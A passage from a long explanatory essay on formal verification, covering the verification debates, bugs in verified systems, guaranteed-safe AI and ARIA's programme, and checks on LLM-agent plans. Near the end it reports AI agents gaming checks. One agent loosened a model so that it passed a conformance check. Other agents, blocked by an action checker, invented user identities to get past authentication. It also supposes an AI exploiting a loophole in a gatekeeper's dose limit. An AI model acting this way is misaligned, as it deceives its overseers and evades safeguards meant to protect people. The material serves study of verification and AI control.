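Smith's paper is part of a long dispute over the value of proofs about programs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because their colleagues read it and look for mistakes. They said proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anyone would want to read them. They also feared that designers who thought a program was proven would remove its safeguards. They cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

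Computers now check proofs, so the lack of human readers matters less. But a machine can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. People still have to check the specification and the domain assumptions for errors, which depends on the kind of scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Their worry about missing safeguards also still applies, since researchers have found bugs in verified software.

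The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that mathematics can give certainty about abstract objects, but a computer is a physical device, and knowledge of physical devices rests on observation. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what will happen when somebody runs a program. This gap between the program and the computer is separate from the one that concerned Smith, between a model and the world around the computer.

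Fetzer criticized Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. Fetzer's quotation left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment", and the logician Jon Barwise copied the quotation into *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* without checking it. When the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point this out, Barwise admitted the mistake but thought the phrase left the question open, because computer scientists use "environment" both for a program's real surroundings and for a mathematical description of them. Hoare's claim is reasonable for the description, and Fetzer's objection applies to the real surroundings. Dudley also noted that when Hoare later described computers as mathematical machines, he added that "all the actual evidence"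 was against this and his other principles.

Barwise thought both sides had trouble separating a mathematical model from the thing it models, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. Theorems about programs are theorems about a model of computation. They apply to real computers to the extent that the model fits, as in any applied mathematics. He thought the fit was unusually good here because people design computers and understand how they work. He therefore rejected Fetzer's conclusion that verification gains little.

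Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, makes a similar distinction, using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. Fetzer showed that nobody can prove code correct and wrongly inferred the same about programs. Hähnle argues that this mistake matters because code seldom behaves differently from its program, so a proof about the program is usually a good guide to the code. The tools that turn programs into code introduce few errors, and computers correct many hardware faults themselves.

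He also shows that a program has no definite meaning until somebody says which features of its setting matter. His example is a short Java procedure that adds 1 to a number. Java stores such a number in 32 bits, so adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. Whether the procedure is correct depends on whether "number" means a number in arithmetic or a number in Java. Choosing arithmetic is strictly wrong, but many verification tools allow it because it makes proofs easier and the programmer often expects numbers to stay small, which is another domain assumption.

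These replies largely answer Fetzer, but not Smith, whose example of the moon concerned the world outside the computer rather than its hardware. Barwise accepted this part of the problem and distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which also requires a reliable model of the system's surroundings and users. He wrote that many so-called bugs are failures to anticipate a situation or a use. He thought a user's beliefs and wishes were far harder to model than a computer or even the solar system.

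In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) replied to Smith that a description can leave something out and still be true. "My jacket is red" is true even if the speaker says nothing about the jacket's size. Ladkin also argued that if people had access to the world only through models, they couldn't tell a good model from a bad one. They evidently can, so they must sometimes be able to describe the world directly. He concluded that some systems, such as those that only do mathematical calculations, need no model of the kind Smith had in mind, and that engineers can prove these systems correct, apart from hardware faults.

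To handle the faults, Ladkin suggested proving a conditional statement, such as "either the hardware has failed or the program behaves as required". A proof can treat operators the same way, by showing that the system will do what it should if they follow their instructions. Such a proof is rigorous, and people can use it to work out whom to call when something goes wrong. But it gives no protection when the condition is false. An engineer could have proved that an A320's reversers will be available promptly after landing if both shock absorbers compress promptly. Like the traffic light's specification, which was met while the cyclist waited, that statement was true at Warsaw only because its condition was false.

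Ladkin refutes Smith's most general claim, since nothing about the moon can spoil a program that finds common divisors. He also shows that the trouble need not come from vagueness or distortion. "The left shock absorber is not compressed" was exact and true of the aircraft at Warsaw, but the designers had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Ladkin agrees, however, that requirements are the logical weak point, and he knows of no device that protects a system against wrong requirements the way his conditional handles hardware faults. For systems such as missile warning, his view is fairly close to Smith's.

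### Adding the environment to the model

A defender of verification can still argue that the designers at Thule should have modelled the moon and that Airbus should have modelled a fast landing on one leg. Engineers do model environments, sometimes to the millisecond, as Jackson and Zave did with their turnstile. If a proof can include the environment, Smith's gap might seem to result from incomplete work.

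A rough model of the Warsaw landing shows how much this can achieve. The aircraft weighed about 58.9 tonnes, and its two main legs together needed a load of 12.6 tonnes, so the wings could carry at most 46.3 tonnes. Lift grows with the square of airspeed if the angle of the wings to the airflow stays the same. Suppose that the wings carried the whole weight at first contact, when the airspeed was 151.5 knots. The speed at which both legs would register the landing is then

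151.5 × √(46.3 / 58.9) ≈ 134 knots

The flight recorder shows 136 knots. An engineer who had done this sum beforehand would have seen that the spoilers and reversers deploy later when pilots add speed for windshear. Instead of assuming that a landed aircraft quickly compresses both legs, she could then have used a more accurate assumption that includes speed, and the attempt to prove R would have failed on paper. Because the assumption is explicit, pilots and test engineers can also challenge it without reading any code. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, similarly describes validating requirements as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

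The calculation is also wrong in several ways, and the close match is partly luck. The right leg was already carrying weight at first contact. The nose came down three seconds later, which changed the angle of the wings, and the nose wheels took some of the load. The calculation assumes that the main legs share the load equally, although the pilots were steering against a crosswind. It also omits the water on the runway, which mattered because wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, and wheels sliding on water may turn too slowly to do so.

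An engineer could add all of these, but she would then need figures for water depth, tyre wear and gusts. If she derives K from more detailed assumptions, the proof depends on those assumptions. However often she repeats this, the proof will have a finite number of premises, and at least one will be a statement about the world that the proof does not establish. The evidence for that premise has to come from measurement or experience.

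Some premises are more doubtful than others. Nobody seriously doubts that a heavier aircraft presses harder on its wheels, and replacing a guess about landings with known physics and measured friction is real progress. Smith acknowledges that models work best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains, where the relevant objects and their relations are well defined in advance. Smith's examples include warehouse stocks and the flight paths of arriving aircraft. Models work less well where people negotiate, learn or act on their own intentions.

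A bigger model also brings its own risks, because it is another long formal text in which people make mistakes. If two of its assumptions contradict each other, every statement follows from them, and the engineer can prove that the system is safe whatever the program does. She can guard against this by looking for a situation in which all the assumptions hold together.

Engineers can also change S so that it depends less on the doubtful assumption. The Warsaw commission recommended that Airbus consider letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the computers' conditions are not met. With such an override, the pilots of flight 2904 could have started braking several seconds earlier. Meeting the requirement that these devices never operate in flight would then depend on a new assumption, that no pilot will use the override in the air.

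## What has gone wrong in formally verified software?

If false premises are the main weakness of proofs about programs, bugs in verified software should turn up where a premise is false, and rarely in the code the proof covers. Two research teams have tested verified software thoroughly enough to check this.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols, but the developers of all three systems had machine-checked proofs that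 their code implemented them correctly.

The team read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that reported success when the prover had crashed |
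| Shim layer | 11 | A server that lost data if it crashed while saving |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Most of its bugs came from false domain assumptions. For example, Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but the servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server was written as if every request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of one.

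One of the 11 bugs did crash code that came from the verified part. A function in Verdi ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover memory use, so it was still valid.

The specification bugs caused no wrong results, but they would have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet has a feature that stops a server from carrying out the same request (a payment, for example) twice. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the standard definition of consistency differently.

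The worst tool bug was also in IronFleet. When its prover crashed, the build tool failed to detect the error message and reported that any program had passed. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed because its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

To see what verification had prevented, the team also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one of these in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug totals with those of the verified systems, which are much smaller and have far fewer users to report bugs. They attribute the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

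In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems that developers had checked by other techniques. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. We can't tell from the study he was criticizing, because it didn't measure how much effort the proofs took or what the same effort spent on testing would have achieved.

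### Testing compilers with random programs

A study of compilers allows a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of test on verified and unverified compilers. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a correct program can give wrong answers.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the team wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of the language. The team translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's translation differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both very widely used.

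One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the C text, that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One of them affected this expression:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert returned false because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns a 32-bit −1 into 4,294,967,295.

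Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject larger numbers, and it did.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, although it was designed to find such bugs and all the other compilers had them. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the front-end code where the bugs had been. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code bugs, even after about six years of processor time.

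This is strong evidence that verification works, and it partly answers Jones, since the developers of GCC and LLVM also test their compilers extensively. We can infer little from it about the features Csmith left out, such as recursion and floating-point numbers. Yang and colleagues still recommend testing verified compilers, because the formal descriptions of C and of the processor are long and easy to get wrong.

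### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4 publish their premises. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Its proofs show that the code does what its specification requires, and for some processors they extend to the binary instructions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for them to hold:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines written directly for the processor (on ARM chips) are correct.
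- **Hardware.** The machine behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it is not too hot or otherwise outside its operating conditions.
- **Caches.** The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly, so they do not affect its behaviour.
- **Start-up.** About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers have thought of every condition that memory must meet while the kernel runs. The proof checker can't tell them if they missed one.
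- **Other devices.** No network card or similar device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly.
- **Hidden channels.** The model includes every route by which information can leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. One program can sometimes learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take, but the theorem covers only the channels in the model, which does not include timing. The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but the developers think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

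Such a list is useful because engineers can check a few assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. An engineer who adds a network card that writes directly to memory can see from the list that she must verify its driver too. The list can also get shorter. Klein (2009) still had to assume a correct compiler, but an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for supported processors. The list covers only the properties that the developers chose to prove, though, and the seL4 project warns that users may expect others.

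### The Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, had an omission that nobody had listed. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved years earlier that an outsider cannot learn the key from this exchange. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic.

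The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. Radio messages get lost, so the access point sends the third message again if it gets no reply. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter that numbers their packets. This is dangerous because the phone encrypts each packet m by combining it with a stream of bits k, which it calculates from the key and the counter. If the counter starts again, two packets get the same stream:

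c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k

c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, so anything added to itself gives zero. An attacker who blocks the phone's reply can trigger the reset, record both encrypted packets and add them to cancel k. If she can guess the content of the first packet, she can work out the content of the second.

In the KRACK attack on WPA2 Wi-Fi, the attacker never learns the key, so the theorem that the key stays secret was true. The proofs modelled how the two sides agree on a key but not how a device installs it, and no theorem stated that a device installs each key only once. That rule was easy to state once people knew about the attack, and suppliers fixed the flaw with software updates.

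### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers lost access to the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Other services there had problems until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

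In this software, one program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. An Enactor checks just once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting very old plans.
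3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one.

DynamoDB's main address in the region then no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Model checkers are good at finding these because they can try every possible order of events. Amazon's engineers have written publicly about using formal models, so did they have one of this software?

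AWS does not mention formal methods in its report. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team discussed them in a talk that December, according to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025). By this second-hand account, the team had not modelled this part of DynamoDB before the outage. Afterwards they built a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a model checker can explore them. They used it to find that later changes to the original design had introduced the race condition.

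The outage is therefore not a failure of verified software. It also doesn't by itself show that Amazon should have modelled the design, because a model of the original design would have rightly passed. To catch the race, engineers would have had to update the model with every change to the code.

They would also have had to include the right details. In Kazuya's automatically generated transcript of the talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Howard explains that the team thought two Enactors could safely work at once because they all apply the same plan and repeating an update changes nothing. On 19 October, however, the Enactors were applying different plans. Younas (2025) published a small model of the race eleven days later, but he acknowledged that he already knew what had gone wrong and could leave out everything else.

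### Models and proofs written by AI

Updating a model with every change used to be too much work for most teams, but AI is making it easier. Surfing Complexity reports that Amazon used its AI assistant to check its new model against the code. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) used ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that uses AI agents to read a system's code, write a model and the properties it should satisfy, run a model checker, and try to reproduce in the real program any failures the checker finds. A run takes about 1.5 to 10 hours, whereas some of the team had earlier spent months writing TLA+ specifications of two systems by hand. In 48 open-source systems, the tool found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team has reported 89 so far, and developers have confirmed 68.

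The agents' first attempts were often poor. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-written models often omit important behaviour and allow states that the real system never reaches. One way to detect a bad model is to record what the program does and check that the model permits it. But an agent can pass this check by making the model more permissive. For example, an agent made a model of the database Kudu fit the recordings by letting a late message erase data that the servers had already committed. Specula caught this because it also checks each model against rules such as "servers never disagree about committed data".

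Behaviour missing from the model is harder to catch. A recording reveals it only if the program behaves that way while being recorded, so the check can miss rare cases, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude from a clean result that there are no bugs, though it matters little for finding bugs, because Specula confirms those on the real program. At Amazon, for example, recordings from ordinary nights might never have included an Enactor delayed for that long.

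The agents also have to work out what counts as correct. The textbook rule for replicated databases is that a committed entry is on disk, but MongoDB can be set to commit entries while they are only in memory, to save time. Specula determined from the project's history that this was deliberate. An agent that always treated the code as correct would turn bugs into requirements, so Specula requires its agents to give evidence for every rule.

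Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, had an AI look for ambiguities in a specification before it wrote any code. This took about a sixth as long as correcting the program afterwards. This is weak evidence that the approach saves time, because it comes from a single case and the task had already been done once the slow way. When the specification grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes left parts of it out of the program.

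AI is better suited to writing proofs than specifications, because a developer can let it keep trying until a proof checker accepts the result. The risk is a bug in the tools around the checker. While IronFleet's prover was crashing, its build tool would have accepted anything, and an AI that makes thousands of attempts is more likely than a person to trigger such a bug.

### Where the remaining errors collect

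All these errors were at the edge of what somebody had proved, or beyond it. In the distributed systems, this edge consisted of the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that these typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of all the code that the proofs relied on. Their tests for these parts alone detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests give the verifier an incorrect program and check that it reports an error. Others disable features at random to see whether the specification requires them.

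Developers can also verify more of the system, as CompCert's did when they extended the proof to more of the front end. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, had no shim-layer bugs. Such extensions will probably become more common as proofs take less work.

Neither method would necessarily have caught the Wi-Fi flaw. The WPA2 proofs contained no statement about installing keys, so there was nothing to test until someone noticed the omission.

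## Can an AI system be proved safe against a model of the world?

Some AI researchers want to put the outside world into the proof from the start. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

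- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A program that produces a guarantee, ideally a proof certificate, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In Jackson and Zave's formula K, S ⊢ R, the world model would be K, the AI's behaviour S and the safety specification R. Jackson and Zave needed only a few facts about turnstiles, but the world model for a powerful AI has to cover every effect of the AI that matters to safety.

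An AI can propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the plan is carried out. Nobody then has to verify the AI's neural network, which is usually far too large for that. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check the proof.

The certificate is a proof that the plan meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of violating it is below a stated figure. It does not cover situations the model leaves out. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include all the relevant effects, but the verifier cannot check that it does.

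### A proof for a drug pump

Suppose an AI chooses the hourly dose for a hospital drug pump. (The drug and figures are invented.) The state x is the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood just after a dose, in milligrams per litre. The forbidden region is x > 10.

Over the next hour the patient's body clears some of the drug and keeps a fraction r. The next dose, of d milligrams, spreads through a volume of V litres. The new concentration is therefore

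x′ = r × x + d/V

Patients differ, so the world model gives ranges instead of exact values. It has r between 0.6 and 0.8 and V between 20 and 40. The gatekeeper refuses any dose above 40 milligrams. If x is at most 10 now, then after the next dose

x′ ≤ 0.8 × 10 + 40/20 = 10

For a new patient, x starts at zero, and every step keeps it at 10 or below, so x never enters the forbidden region however long the pump runs. The proof uses nothing about the AI except the cap on its doses, so it would also hold for a random number generator with the same cap.

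The safe dose can be too low to work. For a patient with r = 0.7 and V = 30, doses of 40 milligrams level off at a concentration of only 4.4. If the drug doesn't work below 6, the gatekeeper prevents effective treatment. Blood tests showing that this patient's r is at most 0.7 and V at least 30 would raise the safe cap to 90 milligrams, because 0.7 × 10 + 90/30 is also 10.

Several things have to be true outside the proof:

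- The patient's r and V are in the given ranges and stay there.
- The patient doesn't arrive with more than 10 milligrams per litre already in the blood.
- The bag contains the drug at the strength on its label.
- The pump delivers the dose the gatekeeper approved and waits a full hour before the next.
- Nobody gives the patient the same drug by another route.
- A concentration of 10 is safe for this patient, given the other drugs he is taking.

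The certificate doesn't cover, for example, a patient with failing kidneys, for whom r might be 0.95. With V = 20, doses of 40 milligrams would raise the concentration to 10.6 at the sixth dose and eventually towards 40.

### How the proposal handles uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed in probabilities, such as a 1% chance that r is above 0.8. When uncertainty is Knightian, as with the ranges for r and V in the pump example, there are no probabilities, so the proof has to hold for every possibility.

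They suggest treating people in the same way, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. The world model lists the things a nurse might do, and the proof must hold whichever she does. If she might skip doses, the pump's proof still holds, since zero is less than 40. If she might also inject any amount of the same drug by hand, the theorem is false whatever the cap. The designer then has to assume that she won't, or find a way to stop her. A longer list is more likely to include what people actually do, but fewer theorems can be proved from it.

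The model may still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it certifies for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a pump that runs for 72 hours with ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 93%. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figure for ε. The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, the bound is 1 − nε, which is slightly lower.

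### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics doubt that anyone can write world models much richer than the pump's. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of rules in a form a proof could use, and that data on the starting conditions are also missing. For example, whether a new molecule is toxic depends on the contents of human cells, which vary from person to person and which nobody can fully measure.

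Some defenders reply that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter. Dalrymple and colleagues include world models derived from those laws as a "very ambitious" option, but they acknowledge that the computation would be immense and that even perfect physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about the cells. The critics are right about this version of the plan. Doctors learn how fast a body clears a drug by measuring it in patients, not by deriving it from quantum theory.

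Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software with random inputs, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His objection is close to Smith's complaint about proofs of correctness. He still wants formal methods to be one part of a wider portfolio.

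The objection is stronger when the AI is good at optimising. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in for harm can work well in normal situations and fail once an AI optimises against it. The same can happen with a world model. Suppose a programmer implements the pump's limit as 40 milligrams per clock hour. Doses at 10:59 and 11:01 would both pass, and together could take the concentration to almost 12. A nurse would be unlikely to do this, but an AI rewarded for fast pain relief might find it. An estimate of ε from years of ordinary use would then be far too low, because the AI would steer towards the cases where the model is wrong.

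### What the defenders reply

One reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly things that can't. The pump's designer needs to know only that a patient's r is no higher than 0.8, not its exact value.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticises the proposal because he thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders say that the idea was much simpler. A board of biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. Such a proof is realistic, and the approach is conservative because the machine rejects any sequence that nobody has assessed. But the proof doesn't show that the listed sequences are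 safe, which the biologists must still judge, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved. The change is still useful because a board can review a list, while nobody can review every sequence that customers might order.

Defenders also recommend the approach only for control and management problems in areas with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots, for chaotic systems, or where the result depends on what particular individuals do. Large groups of people can be easier to predict. The total demand from car charging in a million households is much steadier than the demand from one, unless something like a new night tariff makes them all plug in at once.

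A further safeguard is a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. After four doses, the pump's model allows a concentration of at most 5.9. The patient with failing kidneys would have 7.4, so a blood test at that point would reveal the problem two doses before the limit, and the pump could stop. One critic asked why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor. It needs one because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks part of it.

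Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection applies to every approach, since any strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but the assumptions differ between approaches. A trial on real patients will include some with weak kidneys even if nobody considered kidneys when planning it. The trial relies on future patients being like those in it, while the proof relies on the designer having thought of everything that matters. Each kind of evidence can therefore make up for gaps in the other.

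They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI needs to predict only the effects it is aiming for, while a certificate has to cover every effect that matters to safety. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form no person can inspect.

The defenders' best argument is that a regulator or a rival foreign government can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it and, with suitable cryptography, without seeing the company's secrets. Test results are harder to check this way, because outsiders need to know how the company ran the tests and what it left out.

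### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, has been testing the idea since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

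One of the nine teams funded to explore applications is working on AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to keep the British grid balanced, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

A proof for such a grid would need more than one line of arithmetic. One method uses a function B that assigns a number to each state of the system. B must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every forbidden state, and no step may take B from zero or less to above zero. The system therefore never reaches a forbidden state. For the pump, B(x) = x − 10 works. Nobody could write B by hand for a grid controlled by a neural network, so researchers train a second network to act as B. The revised plan for the programme,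 Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), relies on the fact that checking such a "neural certificate" takes much less computation than finding it.

ARIA has since moved away from physical systems. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without it. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main focus. The existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, though this is still far from a certified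 AI running a supply chain.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, hopes to reach certified controllers for energy or transport as its tools mature.

ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* funding call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. It requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they considered, and a separate team will try to break each system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA has not yet announced the first-round winners, so there are no results yet.

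ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, and it does not report that proofs about physical systems failed. It is therefore still unknown whether the method works for a real grid or hospital. The two sides are closer on the main objection than they seem. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. She writes in her letter about the call, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

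Dalrymple now emphasizes limiting harm. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian* that the science needed to assume advanced AI is reliable would probably not arrive in time. Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* quotes him as saying that the next best thing is "to control and mitigate the downsides".

### Checking the plans of language-model agents

Many AI systems now in use are agents built on large language models. These agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and payment systems. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies relevant to specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for such agents. They found no system that gives formal guarantees for whole tasks.

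The main bottleneck is the specification. People state requirements in ordinary language, and a person or program has to translate them into logic. When OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. A tool that checks only grammar would have accepted most of the wrong translations. The best model with special training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models probably do better.

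A verifier given a wrong specification can find no violation in an unsafe plan. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. An incomplete specification has the same effect. If a hospital specifies only that an agent must never order more than the maximum dose, the agent can order a permitted dose for the wrong patient and still pass.

Checking works best when the possible steps are fixed in advance. One tool in the survey examined 18 agent workflows and found that 55% broke a rule about human approval. The tool can check even a workflow with 5,000 nodes in less than a second. But most agents in realistic use plan as they go, so there is no complete workflow to check beforehand.

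The alternative is to check each action just before the agent takes it. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another, for instance inventing user identities to get past an authentication check. A different system, which steers the model towards a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one, raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

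These results come from single studies in narrow domains. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims. The two enforcement studies still show that proving each action is safe is different from proving that the task is completed safely.

### Which systems suit the approach

The examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper vary greatly in what the world model would have to contain. The last column here is a judgement based on the arguments above.

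| System | What the world model must describe | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | Good |
| Self-driving car | Other road users, roads, weather and the car's own parts | Partial, for listed scenarios with a backup |
| Household robot | The layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's limits | Poor, except for simple limits such as speed |
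| Medical diagnosis agent | The human body and the causes of disease | Poor |

The approach suits systems like the drug pump, where a few measurable quantities determine safety and people know how fast those quantities can change. It also helps if the AI can act only through a narrow channel that a gatekeeper controls, and if there is a safe state to fall back on when the model turns out to be wrong. Much software and some industrial controllers meet these conditions.

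The approach doesn't suit systems whose effects depend mainly on how people respond. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and then model what each user does with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult.

Even so, a certificate can cover part of such a system. A bank can prove that its AI assistant never transfers more than £500 a day unless the customer confirms, even though it can't prove that the assistant never gives bad advice. The certificate is still valid if the assistant persuades a customer to confirm a foolish transfer.

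## How much can testing and statistics say about rare failures?

Running a real system and counting its failures can reveal what a model left out, but rare failures take a long time to appear, and that time is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and the failures are independent of one another. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

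e^(−λn)

An engineer who has seen n clean hours wants to know how high λ could still be. She can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record very unlikely, and the usual threshold for "very unlikely" is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

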